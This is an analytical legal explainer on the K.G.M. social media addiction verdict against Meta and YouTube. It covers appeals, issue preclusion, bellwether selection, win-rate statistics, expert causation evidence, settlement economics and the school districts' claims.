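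The exception is a ruling on an issue that many cases share, such as the expert evidence on general causation. If the Court of Appeal found the science behind that evidence too unreliable for a jury, every injury case in the California group would be at risk. Gonzalez Rogers applies federal rules on expert evidence, so she could still let the same experts testify.

The two companies could also get different results, since each had its own verdict form. YouTube has the stronger argument on causation because K.G.M.'s viewing figures were low in recent years and YouTube barely appears in her medical records. If YouTube won and Meta lost, the court might have to send the case back to decide how much Meta owes, because the jury's 70/30 split assumed that both were responsible.

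**If the court cuts only the punitive damages**, K.G.M. keeps her $3 million in compensation. Removing only YouTube's share of the punitive damages would reduce the total from $6 million to $5.1 million. The court is unlikely to find the punitive damages too high, since they only equal the compensation. It could more easily find that the evidence didn't prove malice.

The reason for the cut would matter more to the other California plaintiffs than the amount. They plan to use many of the same internal documents, so a finding that those documents can't prove malice would make it harder for all of them to win punitive damages. It wouldn't affect their claims for compensation. The federal court would have to take such a ruling seriously in cases under California law, but plaintiffs suing under another state's law would have to meet that state's own test for punitive damages.

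## How far does one plaintiff's win predict the other cases?

The K.G.M. verdict doesn't bind any other jury, and one win is weak evidence of how often other plaintiffs would win. It is more informative about the evidence that every trial will share, such as the companies' internal documents and testimony from experts who say social media can harm teenagers.

### Why other juries can decide differently

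Each new jury will hear about a different plaintiff and reach its own verdict. Judges usually keep jurors from hearing about earlier verdicts because jurors might defer to them.

Other plaintiffs could try to use the verdict through issue preclusion, a rule that sometimes prevents a point finally decided in one case from being argued again in another. A teenager suing Meta would ask the judge to treat Instagram's negligent design as already proved. If the judge agreed, her jury would decide only whether the design had harmed her and how much money she should get.

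In *DKN Holdings v. Faerber* (2015), the California Supreme Court listed the requirements for issue preclusion, the rule that can bar a party from relitigating an issue decided in an earlier case. The first decision must be final. The issue must be identical in both cases, and the parties must have actually litigated it in the first case, where the court had to decide it to reach its judgment. The rule applies only against someone who was a party to the first case or was closely tied to one.

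Meta and YouTube took part in the trial, but the judgment can't bind them in other cases yet because it isn't final. California doesn't treat a judgment as final for that purpose until the appeals are over, which could take until 2028 or later. Federal judges generally have to give a state judgment the same effect that the state's own courts would, so the plaintiffs in Oakland must wait too.

Even if K.G.M. wins on appeal, other plaintiffs will struggle to show that the issue in their cases is identical to the one her jury decided. The jury found Meta negligent without naming a feature or a year. A boy who joined Instagram in 2021 used a different version of the app from the one she joined at nine, and Meta would argue that nobody knows whether the jury objected to anything he used. The most useful finding for him is probably that Meta knew or should have known Instagram was likely to be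 dangerous to minors, because that isn't only about K.G.M. He would still have to prove that Instagram harmed him, since the jury's finding on harm was only about her.

Judges can also refuse to apply the rule when it would be unfair. In *Parklane Hosiery v. Shore* (1979), the US Supreme Court let new plaintiffs use a defendant's earlier loss but warned about conflicting verdicts. Its example was a railway crash that injures 50 passengers, who sue separately. If the railway wins the first 25 cases and loses the 26th, the other 24 passengers shouldn't win automatically. If Meta wins even one of the trials set for 2027, other plaintiffs will find it much harder to rely on the K.G.M. verdict.

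The rule works in only one direction, because a court can't bind people who never had a chance to be heard. If K.G.M. had lost, the other plaintiffs could still have taken their own cases to trial.

### How K.G.M.'s case was chosen

K.G.M.'s case probably entered the pool at random, as AsiaOne reported. *Steps Forward in Social Media Litigation*, by Beasley Allen, one of the plaintiffs' lead firms in the California cases, describes a pool of 10 to 12 cases "randomly selected from categories set by the parties and the court".

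Drawing names from each category makes the pool more likely to cover the main kinds of case. But unless the court draws more names from the larger categories, a plaintiff in a small category is more likely to be chosen than one in a large category.

Judge Kuhl cleared three bellwether cases for trial in November 2025, according to Panish Shea Ravipudi's *Judge Rules Social Media Giants Must Face a Jury to Answer* (2025), and the court chose K.G.M.'s to go first.

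A randomly selected pool of cases can also become less random as plaintiffs withdraw. In litigation over the 2025 Eaton Fire, another Los Angeles judge ordered random replacements for households that withdrew because of concerns about "cherry-picking", according to the Daily Journal's *Judge preserves random selection for Eaton Fire bellwether trial pool*.

The federal court let the two sides choose bellwethers, or test cases, and each side proposed six injury cases in April 2024, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Case Management Order No. 13* (2024). About 80% of the injury plaintiffs were female. The plaintiffs' lawyers picked six female plaintiffs, while the companies picked three male and three female. Judge Gonzalez Rogers wrote that there is "no perfect set of bellwether picks" and accepted the list because the two sides' biases roughly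 cancelled out. Three of the companies' picks were already unavailable because two plaintiffs had refused to be tried in Oakland and a third planned to drop the case.

The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, criticised this kind of selection in *In re Chevron* (1997). About 3,000 people in Houston said Chevron's oil waste had contaminated their neighbourhood, and the trial judge planned to try 30 of their claims, with each side choosing 15. The appeals court called this a trial of the "best" and "worst" cases, and stopped the judge from applying the results to everyone else. It said a true bellwether needs a random sample large enough to give statistically reliable results.

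In *Bellwether Trials* (2008), law professor Alexandra Lahav defends using a random sample of trials to decide the remaining cases. The Federal Judicial Center's guide for judges (Whitney, 2019) is less demanding about how cases are chosen, since most bellwether trials today only inform settlement talks. It treats random draws, the parties' picks and the judge's picks as options, each with drawbacks. A random draw stops lawyers from choosing their best cases, but a small one can easily produce an unusual plaintiff.

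### How typical K.G.M. is

The best figures on the plaintiffs come from the federal group in early 2024. Most are the companies' own counts, reported in *Case Management Order No. 11* (2024) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. The share of plaintiffs suing Meta comes from the same court's *Case Management Order No. 12*.

| | K.G.M. | Federal injury plaintiffs, early 2024 |
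|---|---|---|
| Sex | Female | 77% female |
| Age | 17 when she sued | 46% were 18 or older |
| Sued Meta | Yes | About 95% |
| Alleged addiction or compulsive use | Yes | At least 87% |
| Alleged body dysmorphia | Yes | 23% |
| Alleged a suicide | No | 13% |

K.G.M. looks fairly typical on the first four rows of the table. Her body dysmorphia is less common but not rare. The suicide cases differ most from hers, because a jury would be setting damages for a death and the person who died couldn't testify.

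The figures cover only about 220 people, and the federal group now has more than 3,000 cases. The California plaintiffs may also differ from the federal ones.

Gonzalez Rogers listed age at first use among the factors that matter, but her order gives no figures for it. K.G.M. started on YouTube at six and Instagram at nine. That is young, but the US Surgeon General's 2023 advisory estimated that nearly 40% of children aged 8 to 12 used social media. Meta's documents about attracting younger children would be less useful to a plaintiff who joined at 15.

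Time spent online is harder to compare because people remember it badly. Some federal plaintiffs reported daily use on their forms that added up to more than 24 hours, and plaintiffs in eight of the twelve proposed bellwether cases tried to correct details such as which apps they had used and the age they started. The companies' records can settle some of these details once a case is under way, as they did for K.G.M.'s recent YouTube viewing.

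Her troubled home life may not be unusual either. In September 2026, before the next Los Angeles trial, the two sides argued over whether jurors should hear about alleged domestic violence in the plaintiffs' homes, according to Law360's *Social Media Cos., Teens Spar Over Evidence Ahead Of Trials*. The companies can probably offer another explanation for many plaintiffs' distress, but the K.G.M. jury heard plenty of evidence of this kind and still found for the plaintiff.

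### What one win says about the odds

A simple calculation shows how little one verdict can tell us about the plaintiffs' overall win rate, the share of cases they would win if every case went to trial. Suppose we knew nothing before the verdict and treated every rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely. The expected rate would then be 50%.

The expected win rate is the number of wins plus one, divided by the number of trials plus two. One win in one trial gives (1 + 1) / (1 + 2), or 2/3.

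After one win, the range of plausible win rates for plaintiffs is still very wide. The probability that the true rate is below any value *p* is *p*². There is a 2.5% chance that it is below about 16% (0.16² ≈ 0.025) and a 2.5% chance that it is above about 99%, which leaves a 95% chance that it is in between. There is also a 25% chance (0.5²) that plaintiffs would lose more often than they won.

| Verdicts so far | Expected win rate | 95% range |
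|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 2.5% to 97.5% |
| One win | 67% | 16% to 99% |
| One win, one loss | 50% | 9% to 91% |
| Seven wins, three losses | 67% | 39% to 89% |

A single loss would bring the estimate back to 50%. Even ten verdicts would leave a wide range.

Lawyers on both sides knew something about the cases before the trial, so the verdict should have changed their expectations less than those of someone who knew nothing. For example, a lawyer whose prior knowledge was equivalent to seeing four plaintiffs win and four lose would raise their estimate of the next plaintiff's chance of winning from 50% to only about 55%.

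The jury's 10-2 vote on liability helps a little in predicting other cases, because it suggests that the result didn't depend on one unusual juror. But the jurors heard the same evidence and deliberated together, so their votes are much weaker evidence than twelve separate trials would be.

The calculation also assumes that the cases reaching a verdict are a random sample, which they aren't. The companies can settle the cases they most fear losing, and plaintiffs can drop weak ones. R.K.C., the Florida teenager due to go second, dropped his claims against Meta without any payment from it, the Daily Journal reported. The other three companies had settled with him. We don't know why he dropped the Meta claims, but anyone who counts K.G.M.'s win should consider his case too.

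Nor does a win rate say anything about money. Two plaintiffs could both win, with one receiving $50,000 and the other $50 million.

### What later trials can reuse

The internal documents are the same whoever is suing, and a Meta employee's comparison of Instagram to a drug will be as awkward for the company in later trials as it was in K.G.M.'s. Her jury found malice partly because of such documents, so her win is good evidence that other juries could take them seriously.

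Later juries may see more of Meta's internal documents. Meta told Kuhl in September 2026 that it was reconsidering which documents it could withhold as confidential legal communications, after Gonzalez Rogers rejected its claim over one workplace chat. Meta had won most of those disputes, so it may release few additional documents.

The executives' evidence can also carry over. In July 2026 Kuhl ruled on how both sides could reuse it in later bellwethers, according to Daily Journal's *LA Judge narrows evidence disputes before 2nd social media trial* (2026). This could help either side. One of K.G.M.'s jurors disliked the way Mark Zuckerberg changed his testimony, and plaintiffs' lawyers can now quote Zuckerberg's earlier answers back to him, but he also knows what they are likely to ask.

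Other plaintiffs can reuse part of the failure-to-warn claim. Before the trial, the Los Angeles Superior Court cited evidence from the plaintiffs' expert on warnings, who said that they should be "large" and "prominently placed". That evidence applies to any user. But K.G.M. also relied on her mother's testimony that a warning would have changed what she did. A plaintiff whose parents read about the risks and allowed Instagram anyway would have a weaker claim.

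### Can social media cause this kind of harm?

Every injury plaintiff has to show general causation (that the platforms can cause this kind of harm) and specific causation (that they harmed this plaintiff). The same experts can give much the same evidence on general causation at each trial, so a ruling against those experts could end thousands of cases at once.

This happened in the federal Tylenol litigation, where plaintiffs said that taking the painkiller during pregnancy caused autism or ADHD. Judge Denise Cote excluded all of the plaintiffs' general causation experts, then ordered the plaintiffs to explain why she shouldn't dismiss every remaining case, according to Winston & Strawn's *Trio of Tylenol Product Liability Opinions Exemplifies Effective Judicial Gatekeeping*.

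In California, the social media companies likewise asked Kuhl to exclude all eleven of the plaintiffs' general causation experts. In September 2025, she let ten of them testify. *Judge Permits 10 Plaintiffs' Experts to Testify in Social Media Addiction Cases* (Bronstad, 2025) reports that the eleventh, a Danish psychologist, hadn't given a method for reaching her opinions.

The Los Angeles Superior Court's 2025 ruling in *Social Media Cases* explains that a California judge excludes only clearly unreliable expert evidence and doesn't choose between competing scientists. Judge Kuhl relied on *Garner v. BNSF Railway* (2024), in which a state appeals court let experts blame diesel exhaust for a man's lymphoma although no study had stated that conclusion. An expert may draw on many studies and judge whether a correlation reflects a cause, as long as the reasoning is sound.

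Dr Gary Goldfield, for example, reviewed five years of meta-analyses, which combine the results of many studies. He then applied the Bradford Hill criteria, nine considerations for judging whether a correlation is causal. They include how strong the link is, whether the supposed cause came first, and whether more exposure goes with more harm.

The companies objected that Goldfield had lumped together different illnesses and different apps. Judge Cote had criticised a similar approach in the Tylenol case. Kuhl replied that the Tylenol plaintiffs were suing over only two conditions, whereas the social media plaintiffs allege many kinds of mental and emotional harm. But she barred Goldfield from telling jurors what the companies knew or should have known.

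Kuhl's argument about content was her weakest. Many of the studies found a link between social media use and poor mental health regardless of what the participants were viewing, and she thought this tended to suggest that the platforms' design was responsible. But a study that doesn't separate types of content can't rule out content as the cause. If half of the teenagers were looking at harmful posts, the average user would seem worse off even if infinite scroll had no effect.

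In the federal cases, Gonzalez Rogers excluded key opinions from the companies' experts in March 2026, according to Daily Journal's *Defense experts barred in federal social media addiction trial* (2026).

Recent research supports parts of both sides' cases:

- Nagata and colleagues (2025), in *Social Media Use and Depressive Symptoms During Early Adolescence*, followed nearly 12,000 American children for three years. When a child's use rose above its usual level, depressive symptoms tended to rise the following year. Higher symptoms didn't predict more use later.
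- Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Addictive Screen Use Trajectories*, found that children whose social media use was highly or increasingly addictive had at least twice the risk of suicidal behaviour. Total screen time at the start showed no such link.
- Qiqi Cheng and colleagues at the University of Manchester reported in January 2026 that heavier social media use didn't predict later anxiety or depression among about 25,000 pupils aged 11 to 14.

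The second result fits the plaintiffs' argument best, because they blame compulsive use and not just hours online. But all three studies are observational, so something else, such as trouble at home, could explain both the use and the distress. None isolates the effect of autoplay or infinite scroll. The evidence is strong enough to put before a jury, but experts can disagree about it, and another jury could reasonably believe the companies' experts.

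### Did it harm this plaintiff?

Each plaintiff has to prove specific causation separately. Dr Bagot's opinion that K.G.M. was addicted does not help a teenager whom Bagot has never examined, and neither do K.G.M.'s therapy notes.

An individual plaintiff can lose even when the general science is good enough for a jury. In *Engilis v. Monsanto*, a man blamed a weedkiller for his cancer, but his expert hadn't reliably ruled out obesity as a cause. The judge excluded the expert and ended the case, and the Ninth Circuit agreed, according to the law firm Duane Morris. The companies could cite that decision in Oakland to challenge an expert who can't explain why family conflict or an earlier illness doesn't account for a teenager's depression.

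K.G.M. benefited from California's substantial factor test, under which the platforms could be one cause among several. Kuhl has compared the jurors' task to an employment case in which a woman sues over an unfair dismissal that left her depressed. She was also going through a divorce, so the jury has to work out how much of her distress came from losing her job.

Some plaintiffs may not need a medical expert for every injury. At a hearing on the experts, Judge Kuhl asked whether plaintiffs could themselves tell a jury that social media had caused some of their emotional distress, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Social Media Judge Eyes Users' Authority to Testify on Distress*. In earlier federal litigation over the cholesterol drug Lipitor, the court did not let plaintiffs testify that the drug gave them diabetes.

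Ashley Simonsen, a lawyer for Meta, argued that only an expert can identify the medical cause of a physical injury. According to Bloomberg Government's *New Social Media Company Documents Revealed as Case Nears Trial*, Kuhl asked her, "What's the dividing line here?" People can usually tell when an argument has upset them, but they are less able to tell what caused an eating disorder. Plaintiffs with diagnosed illnesses will probably depend more on experts than those claiming ordinary distress will.

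### The argument over a joint trial

The two sides disagree about how alike the cases are. In August 2026, lawyers for S.J. and K.D.B. asked Kuhl to try the two teenagers' claims together. The companies objected, citing the teenagers' different histories and injuries. A lawyer for Meta told Kuhl that they were "fundamentally different cases", according to Law360's *Social Media Cos. Fight Bid To Merge 2 Bellwether Trials In LA*.

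A joint trial would have saved a lot of time. The same executives and general causation experts could have testified once instead of twice.

The companies had good reason to worry about joint trials. Jurors who hear about two ill teenagers may find it easier to believe that the apps caused both illnesses, even if neither case is convincing alone. A sympathetic plaintiff can also help one with a weaker case. In *Asbestos Litigation* (2006), the economist Michelle White found that combining asbestos cases tended to raise what plaintiffs could expect to win.

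Kuhl allowed the joint trial and found that it wouldn't unfairly prejudice the companies, the Daily Journal reported. The jurors could still have reached a different verdict for each teenager, but both teenagers settled before any jury decided their cases. Lawyers would have learned less from two verdicts by the same jury than from two by separate juries, because the same jurors' views of Meta's documents or executives would have affected both.

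Each side's position on the joint trial could work against its wider interests. A win for Meta in one of these cases would be weak evidence about the rest if, as Meta argues, they are fundamentally different. But if the plaintiffs' lawyers are right that the cases are alike, a loss in 2027 should lower the value of their other claims, just as K.G.M.'s win raised it.

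## Did the verdict push the companies to settle with other young plaintiffs?

The verdict for K.G.M. probably gave YouTube and Meta a reason to settle, since both fought her in court but later settled with other teenagers just before trial. TikTok and Snap were already settling before any jury had decided a case, so the verdict doesn't explain why they did. All the terms are confidential, including the amounts, so it is hard to tell how much the verdict changed.

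### The settlements in order

Snap and TikTok settled with K.G.M. shortly before her trial began on 27 January 2026, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. Two months later, the jury found against Meta and YouTube, the two remaining defendants.

R.K.C., a 15-year-old boy from Florida, was due to go to trial next, on 27 July. YouTube settled with him in late June and TikTok about a week later. *TikTok settles second addiction case* (Stan, 2026) reported TikTok's deal on 30 June, while *US teenager drops suit against Meta in social media addiction case* (The Straits Times, 2026) dates it to 1 July. Snap settled on 20 July, leaving Meta as the only defendant. Two days later, R.K.C. dropped his claims against Meta without receiving any payment. He was the first plaintiff to withdraw a bellwether addiction case that had a trial date, according to *Meta avoids second social media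 addiction trial as teenage plaintiff drops case* (Constantin, 2026).

Within a month, on 20 August, another plaintiff dropped her claims against Meta, Google and Snap. P. M-Y., a 15-year-old girl from New Jersey, had one of three bellwether cases due for trial in October. The companies said they had paid her nothing. TikTok had already settled with her, as reported in Claims Journal's *Teen Drops Lawsuit Against Meta, Google and Snap Ahead of Trial* (2026).

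The other two October plaintiffs were S.J., a 16-year-old from Illinois, and K.D.B., an 18-year-old from Mississippi. Both said that heavy use of the apps had contributed to their depression, anxiety and eating disorders. Judge Kuhl had joined their cases for a single trial, and the companies left it one at a time:

- TikTok had settled with both by 21 August.
- YouTube was still a defendant on 1 September, when the Daily Journal reported the order for a joint trial. It had settled by 28 October, when jury selection began with only Meta and Snap at the defence table, according to Law360's *Jury Selection Starts In 2nd Social Media Bellwether In LA*.
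- Meta settled with S.J. about a week before it settled with K.D.B., according to CBS News' *Meta settles lawsuit alleging that social media is addictive, averting November trial*. Its lawyer told Kuhl about the K.D.B. deal on the morning of Friday 30 October.
- Snap settled with both teenagers on Monday 2 November, two days before opening statements were due.

After Meta's exit, the case continued against Snap alone. That Friday, Kuhl and the lawyers agreed on a new description of the case to read to potential jurors and discussed how long the trial would now take, according to *Woman Settles With Meta; She, Second Plaintiff Proceed to Trial vs. Snap* (2026). Jury selection was due to continue the following Monday.

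The table shows how each company left each case.

| | K.G.M. | R.K.C. | P. M-Y. | S.J. and K.D.B. |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TikTok | Settled | Settled | Settled | Settled |
| Snap | Settled | Settled | Plaintiff withdrew | Settled |
| YouTube | Lost at trial | Settled | Plaintiff withdrew | Settled |
| Meta | Lost at trial | Plaintiff withdrew | Plaintiff withdrew | Settled |

TikTok has settled with all five plaintiffs. Meta has settled with only two, and it did so at the last moment.

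### What a settlement is worth to the company

The most a company should pay to settle is roughly its expected loss at trial, plus the trial costs it would save, plus what avoiding another public trial is worth to it.

The expected loss is the chance of losing, times the chance that the award survives an appeal, times the size of the award. If Meta had a 50% chance of losing to K.D.B., the jury would have awarded the same $4.2 million against it that K.G.M.'s jury did, and the award had a 60% chance of surviving an appeal, Meta's expected loss was 0.5 × 0.6 × $4.2 million, or $1.26 million. These inputs are assumptions, not estimates from either side.

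The trial itself could easily cost Meta more than its expected loss of about $1.2 million. Ten lawyers working 60 hours a week for eight weeks at $1,000 an hour would cost $4.8 million, before Meta paid any experts. On these figures, Meta would save money by settling with K.D.B. for anything up to about $6 million.

The next table changes one assumption at a time. It leaves out the value of avoiding publicity, which is much harder to estimate.

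| Assumption | Expected loss | Trial costs saved | Most Meta should pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting figures | $1.26 million | $4.8 million | $6.06 million |
| 10% chance of losing | $0.25 million | $4.8 million | $5.05 million |
| 10% chance of reversal | $1.89 million | $4.8 million | $6.69 million |
| Award ten times as large | $12.6 million | $4.8 million | $17.4 million |
| Case has no trial date | $1.26 million | None yet | $1.26 million |

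The plaintiff also has a minimum price. With the same odds, K.D.B.'s claim against Meta would be worth $1.26 million to her before legal fees. She might accept less to avoid the risk of getting nothing or weeks of lawyers discussing her mental health in public. Any settlement between her minimum and Meta's maximum leaves both better off, which helps explain why few American civil cases reach a verdict.

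The bottom row helps explain why the companies settle bellwether cases and leave thousands of others unsettled. Settling with a plaintiff who is years away from a courtroom doesn't save Meta a trial. The bellwether plaintiffs may also have received much more than others with similar injuries can expect, because they had a trial date to bargain with.

The timing is a little odd if Meta settled mainly to save on legal fees, because by late October it had already paid for most of the preparation. Settling with S.J. alone also saved it little, because the same trial would have gone ahead with K.D.B. But waiting lets both sides learn what evidence the judge will allow jurors to hear and, during jury selection, what people in Los Angeles think of the companies. A firm trial date also makes it harder for either side to hold out for a better price.

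### How much is it worth to avoid another verdict?

The risk that a second loss would raise the price of thousands of other cases is not in itself a reason for Meta to pay a great deal to settle, because a win would lower that price. Suppose a lawyer's estimate of the plaintiffs' chances rose from 50% to about 55% after the K.G.M. verdict. A win for the next plaintiff would raise it by a few more points, and a loss for that plaintiff would bring it back to 50%. Weighted by their probabilities, the two changes cancel out.

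So Meta can't expect a trial to raise the cost of settling the other cases on average, unless it privately rates its chances lower than the plaintiffs' lawyers do. But it can expect a trial to be unpleasant however it ends. *Snap settles US social media trial days after Meta* (Kitson, 2026) notes that settling keeps executives off the witness stand and internal documents out of the public domain. Mark Zuckerberg's changing testimony had bothered at least one of K.G.M.'s jurors, and in July a Los Angeles judge ordered him to testify again, according to Law360's *Meta's Zuckerberg Ordered Back For 2nd LA Social Media Trial*. Zuckerberg and Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, were both expected as witnesses against Meta in the S.J. and K.D.B. trial.

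Snap may have had more to lose from a public trial than Meta did, since many of Meta's most embarrassing documents had already come out. *Snap settles social media addiction lawsuit to avoid trial* (Bell, 2026) reported that Snap had never faced a jury over these claims and that its chief executive, Evan Spiegel, was due to testify. Sarah Gardner, a child safety expert and long-time critic of Snap, told Bansal that she thought the company was afraid of what its internal documents would reveal. That's plausible, but Gardner is an outsider guessing at Snap's motives.

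This model doesn't explain why Meta paid R.K.C. and P. M-Y. nothing. Even with a 10% chance of losing, it should have been willing to pay up to $5 million to avoid a trial. The likely reason is that Meta also has to consider the other plaintiffs. If lawyers learn that it will pay to get rid of any case with a trial date, they have more reason to bring weak cases and push them towards trial. Paying even $100,000 each to 3,300 plaintiffs would cost $330 million. Meta therefore benefits from a reputation for refusing to pay, but it has to risk some trials to keep it.

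### Was it the verdict?

YouTube's settlements are the best evidence that the verdict pushed the companies to settle. YouTube had a fairly strong defence against K.G.M. based on her viewing data, but it lost at trial. Kuhl upheld the verdict on 9 June. About two weeks later, YouTube became the first company to settle with R.K.C., a month before his trial, and it later settled with S.J. and K.D.B.

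Still, YouTube might have settled with R.K.C. even if it had won against K.G.M. The two plaintiffs had different histories, and we don't know how much either of them asked for. If, for example, K.G.M. wanted $10 million before her trial and R.K.C. wanted $200,000, the difference in price might explain YouTube's decision to settle better than the verdict does.

Meta's record is less clear. It also fought the first case and settled a later one, but it kept fighting R.K.C.'s case until he withdrew in July, four months after the verdict. Its spokesperson said then that "we will not back away from defending ourselves against baseless lawsuits". Meta's decision not to settle with R.K.C. suggests that the verdict alone did not frighten it into settling.

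Several other things had changed by October:

- Kuhl had ordered a joint trial, so Meta could have lost to both teenagers at once.
- Meta had agreed in August to pay the states up to $17.1 billion, so refusing to settle with anyone was no longer a believable position.
- A New Mexico judge had ordered it to pay $25 billion in a separate case over Facebook users' privacy and its handling of hate speech, and Meta may not have wanted another public fight in the same month.

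S.J. and K.D.B. may simply have had better cases than the two who withdrew. Claims Journal's *Meta Settles With Teen During Trial Testing Claims Social Media Caused Depression* (2026) reports that the pair started on YouTube as early as age three and on the other apps at around nine, and that they blamed autoplay and infinite scroll. That would make them much like K.G.M., and the verdict would be a better guide to what their jury might do. But Kitson, also describing court documents, gives their starting ages as 13 and 15. If those ages apply to all the apps, the evidence that Meta pursued younger children would have helped them less.

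The verdict can't have prompted TikTok and Snap to start settling, because they settled with K.G.M. before any jury had ruled against any of the companies. They kept settling after the verdict, which may have raised the amounts they paid, but the fact that they kept settling doesn't show whether it did.

Knowing the settlement amounts would largely answer this question. If, for example, Snap paid K.G.M. $500,000 in January and K.D.B. $2 million in November for similar injuries, the verdict would be the obvious explanation. If the two payments were about equal, the verdict probably made little difference to Snap. The companies have good reason to keep these figures secret, since every other plaintiff's lawyer would use them as a starting point in negotiations.

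In the model, the verdict also has a fairly small direct effect. Raising the plaintiffs' chances from 50% to 55% adds only about $126,000 to Meta's expected loss in a $4.2 million case, while settling could save millions in trial costs with or without the verdict. The effect would be larger if Meta had been confident before March. If its estimate of losing had risen from 20% to 50%, its expected loss would have grown by about $756,000, which is still less than two weeks of trial might cost, on the figures above.

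### What each side says

Neither side has said publicly that the verdict caused a settlement. People close to Meta told the news agency AFP that it settled "for business reasons", according to Kitson, which is consistent with nearly every explanation above. Snap said it was glad to have reached an amicable settlement.

The plaintiffs' lawyers present the settlements as progress towards holding the companies to account. "We believe this jury would have found the companies' conduct reprehensible," Mark Lanier, who led K.G.M.'s trial team and was trial counsel in this case too, said in CBS News' *Snap reaches settlement in social media addiction lawsuit ahead of trial*. The jury had not been fully chosen and had heard no evidence, so his statement is evidence of little beyond his own confidence. Experts who spoke to Bansal also thought the companies were worried about their chances with juries.

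The two sides disagree most about the plaintiffs who withdrew. R.K.C.'s lawyers said he dropped the Meta claims because of the "overall successful result of the litigation" and because he worried about a gruelling trial lasting weeks. Meta said his claims "never held up". Both accounts could be partly right. R.K.C. already had settlements from three companies, so he had less to gain from a trial than K.G.M. did. But he would presumably have taken a reasonable sum from Meta if it had offered one.

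P. M-Y.'s lawyer, Emily Jeffcott, said her client wanted to resume her life. Meta said the girl had a significant mental health condition before she used social media and that many of the other cases "fit the same pattern" (Claims Journal). K.G.M. won even though she also had serious problems at home, so this pattern doesn't guarantee Meta a victory. But a plaintiff with an earlier diagnosis would find it harder to prove that the apps harmed her.

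These withdrawals are also the clearest sign that the verdict hasn't made every case valuable. Two of the four plaintiffs next in line after K.G.M. dropped their claims against Meta without payment while her $6 million award still stood.

### The next Los Angeles trials

The next trial is set for 16 March 2027. Three cases remain from the first group that Kuhl sent to discovery, and the plaintiffs have until the end of 2026 to ask for a joint trial. Kuhl wants all three ready by March because she may try more than one of them then, according to the Daily Journal. As of early December, the press does not appear to have reported which plaintiff will go first.

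Having three cases ready makes it more expensive to avoid a trial by settling. In July, R.K.C.'s withdrawal meant that no trial took place, and the next was about three months away. In March, a company that settles with one plaintiff may still face another, and it would have to settle with all three to be sure of avoiding a jury. Another round is due to start on 6 August.

Lanier says the plaintiffs' lawyers "will keep trying these cases" until the companies make permanent design changes, according to Claims Journal's *Snap Finalizing Settlement to Avoid LA Trial on Addiction Claims* (2026). They have tried only one so far. A lawyer must act in the client's interest, and a teenager with a good offer may not want to reject it so that others can learn what a jury would do.

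### Why there is no global settlement

A global settlement would resolve most or all of the injury cases in one agreement. As of early December 2026, the press does not appear to have reported any talks about one or the appointment of a mediator. Such talks are usually confidential, so they could still be under way.

One obstacle is that the two sides have little evidence of what the cases are worth. Bellwether trials are supposed to provide it, but the companies have settled with or outlasted every plaintiff since K.G.M., so her $6 million verdict is the only public figure. Lawyers who took part in the secret settlements know those amounts, but an amount paid to avoid an imminent trial is a poor guide to the value of a case with no trial date.

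The appeals are probably a bigger obstacle to settlement. If the California Court of Appeal decides that Section 230 protects the platforms' features, most of the California cases could lose nearly all their value at once. Suppose the cases would cost Meta $3.5 billion if K.G.M. wins on appeal and nothing if she loses. If Meta thinks it has a 60% chance of winning, it should value them at $1.4 billion. If the plaintiffs' lawyers put Meta's chance at 20%, they should value them at $2.8 billion. The two sides would then be $1.4 billion apart even if they agreed about every plaintiff's injuries.

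Saved trial costs can close a gap like that in one bellwether case, but they do much less across 3,300 cases because the court could never try more than a small fraction of them. Meta can settle the few that are about to go to trial and wait for the appeals court to rule, perhaps until 2028. If it loses the appeal, it risks paying much more to settle the rest.

Even if the two sides agreed on a total, somebody would have to divide it among plaintiffs whose harms may range from a year of lost sleep to death by suicide. Settlements of this kind usually pay according to a schedule based on each plaintiff's injuries and the strength of their proof, and the companies would want to check the claims first. Some plaintiffs may not have usable claims, and lawyers may be unable to reach others.

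Meta would also want the deal to end the litigation, and that may be impossible. Each plaintiff has a separate lawsuit and can refuse an offer. In California, a judge must approve settlements for plaintiffs under 18. A deal with everyone in Kuhl's court wouldn't resolve the federal cases, the more than 100,000 arbitration demands, or the claims of children who haven't sued yet. Most states give children extra time to bring injury claims, so a ten-year-old who uses Instagram today might be able to sue well into the 2030s.

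A company can reduce this last problem by changing its product, because children who join later would have weaker claims if the features were gone. Lanier says he wants such changes. Meta has already promised the states some changes to how Instagram and Facebook work for teenagers, but it would have to decide whether to give up more of the features that keep people on its apps. Each of the four companies would face that choice separately, and TikTok, which has settled every bellwether case so far, might well reach a deal years before Meta does.

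## How does the verdict bear on the school districts' cases?

The K.G.M. verdict helps school districts argue that the companies were careless with children, but each district still has to prove what that carelessness cost its schools. No jury has decided such a claim yet. Breathitt County, a rural Kentucky district with about 1,600 students, came closest, but all four defendants settled with it in May 2026 for a combined $27 million.

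### From one teenager to a whole student body

K.G.M. had to prove that the platforms harmed her, whereas a school district has to prove that a platform's design was defective, that the defects led students to use the platform compulsively, that this disrupted the schools, and that the disruption cost money. A district can't question every student in court, so it relies on surveys, staff testimony and experts.

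The districts are suing for negligence and public nuisance. A district that proves negligence gets compensation for its own losses. In a nuisance case, a judge can also order whoever caused the problem to stop or fix it.

Judge Gonzalez Rogers of the US District Court for the Northern District of California cleared both claims for trial in an *Order Denying Motion for Summary Judgment* on 9 February 2026, about six weeks before the K.G.M. verdict. The companies had argued that Breathitt sued too late, couldn't prove causation and wanted money the law doesn't allow.

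Kentucky uses a substantial factor test for causation, much like California's. In a 2021 survey, 19% of Breathitt's sixth graders, who are mostly 11 or 12, said they checked social media every couple of minutes. A school counsellor said she spent most of her day dealing with the effects of social media. The companies objected that much of this evidence concerned social media in general. Gonzalez Rogers replied that students used all the defendants' platforms, which an expert ranked as the five most popular with teenagers, and that jurors could infer the link to those platforms.

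Because of the judge's earlier Section 230 rulings, Breathitt's design claim rested on defects such as weak age checks and poor parental controls, not on endless feeds.

Age checks were probably Breathitt's best argument about its youngest students, because children under 13 weren't supposed to have ordinary accounts. They matter much less for a 16-year-old, so for older students the district needed the other defects, where the evidence is easier to dispute. For example, only 0.38% of young people's Instagram accounts had parental controls switched on, which could mean that Meta designed the controls badly or that few parents wanted them.

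The companies also said they had no duty to warn a school district, which doesn't use their apps the way a student does. In response, Gonzalez Rogers cited the companies' own documents. A Meta employee wrote about the need to optimise for "sneaking a look at your phone under your desk", and a YouTube document described investing in schools to bring children into Google's "ecosystem". This evidence may be more useful to districts than anything the K.G.M. jury saw, because it helps show that the companies could have foreseen trouble in classrooms.

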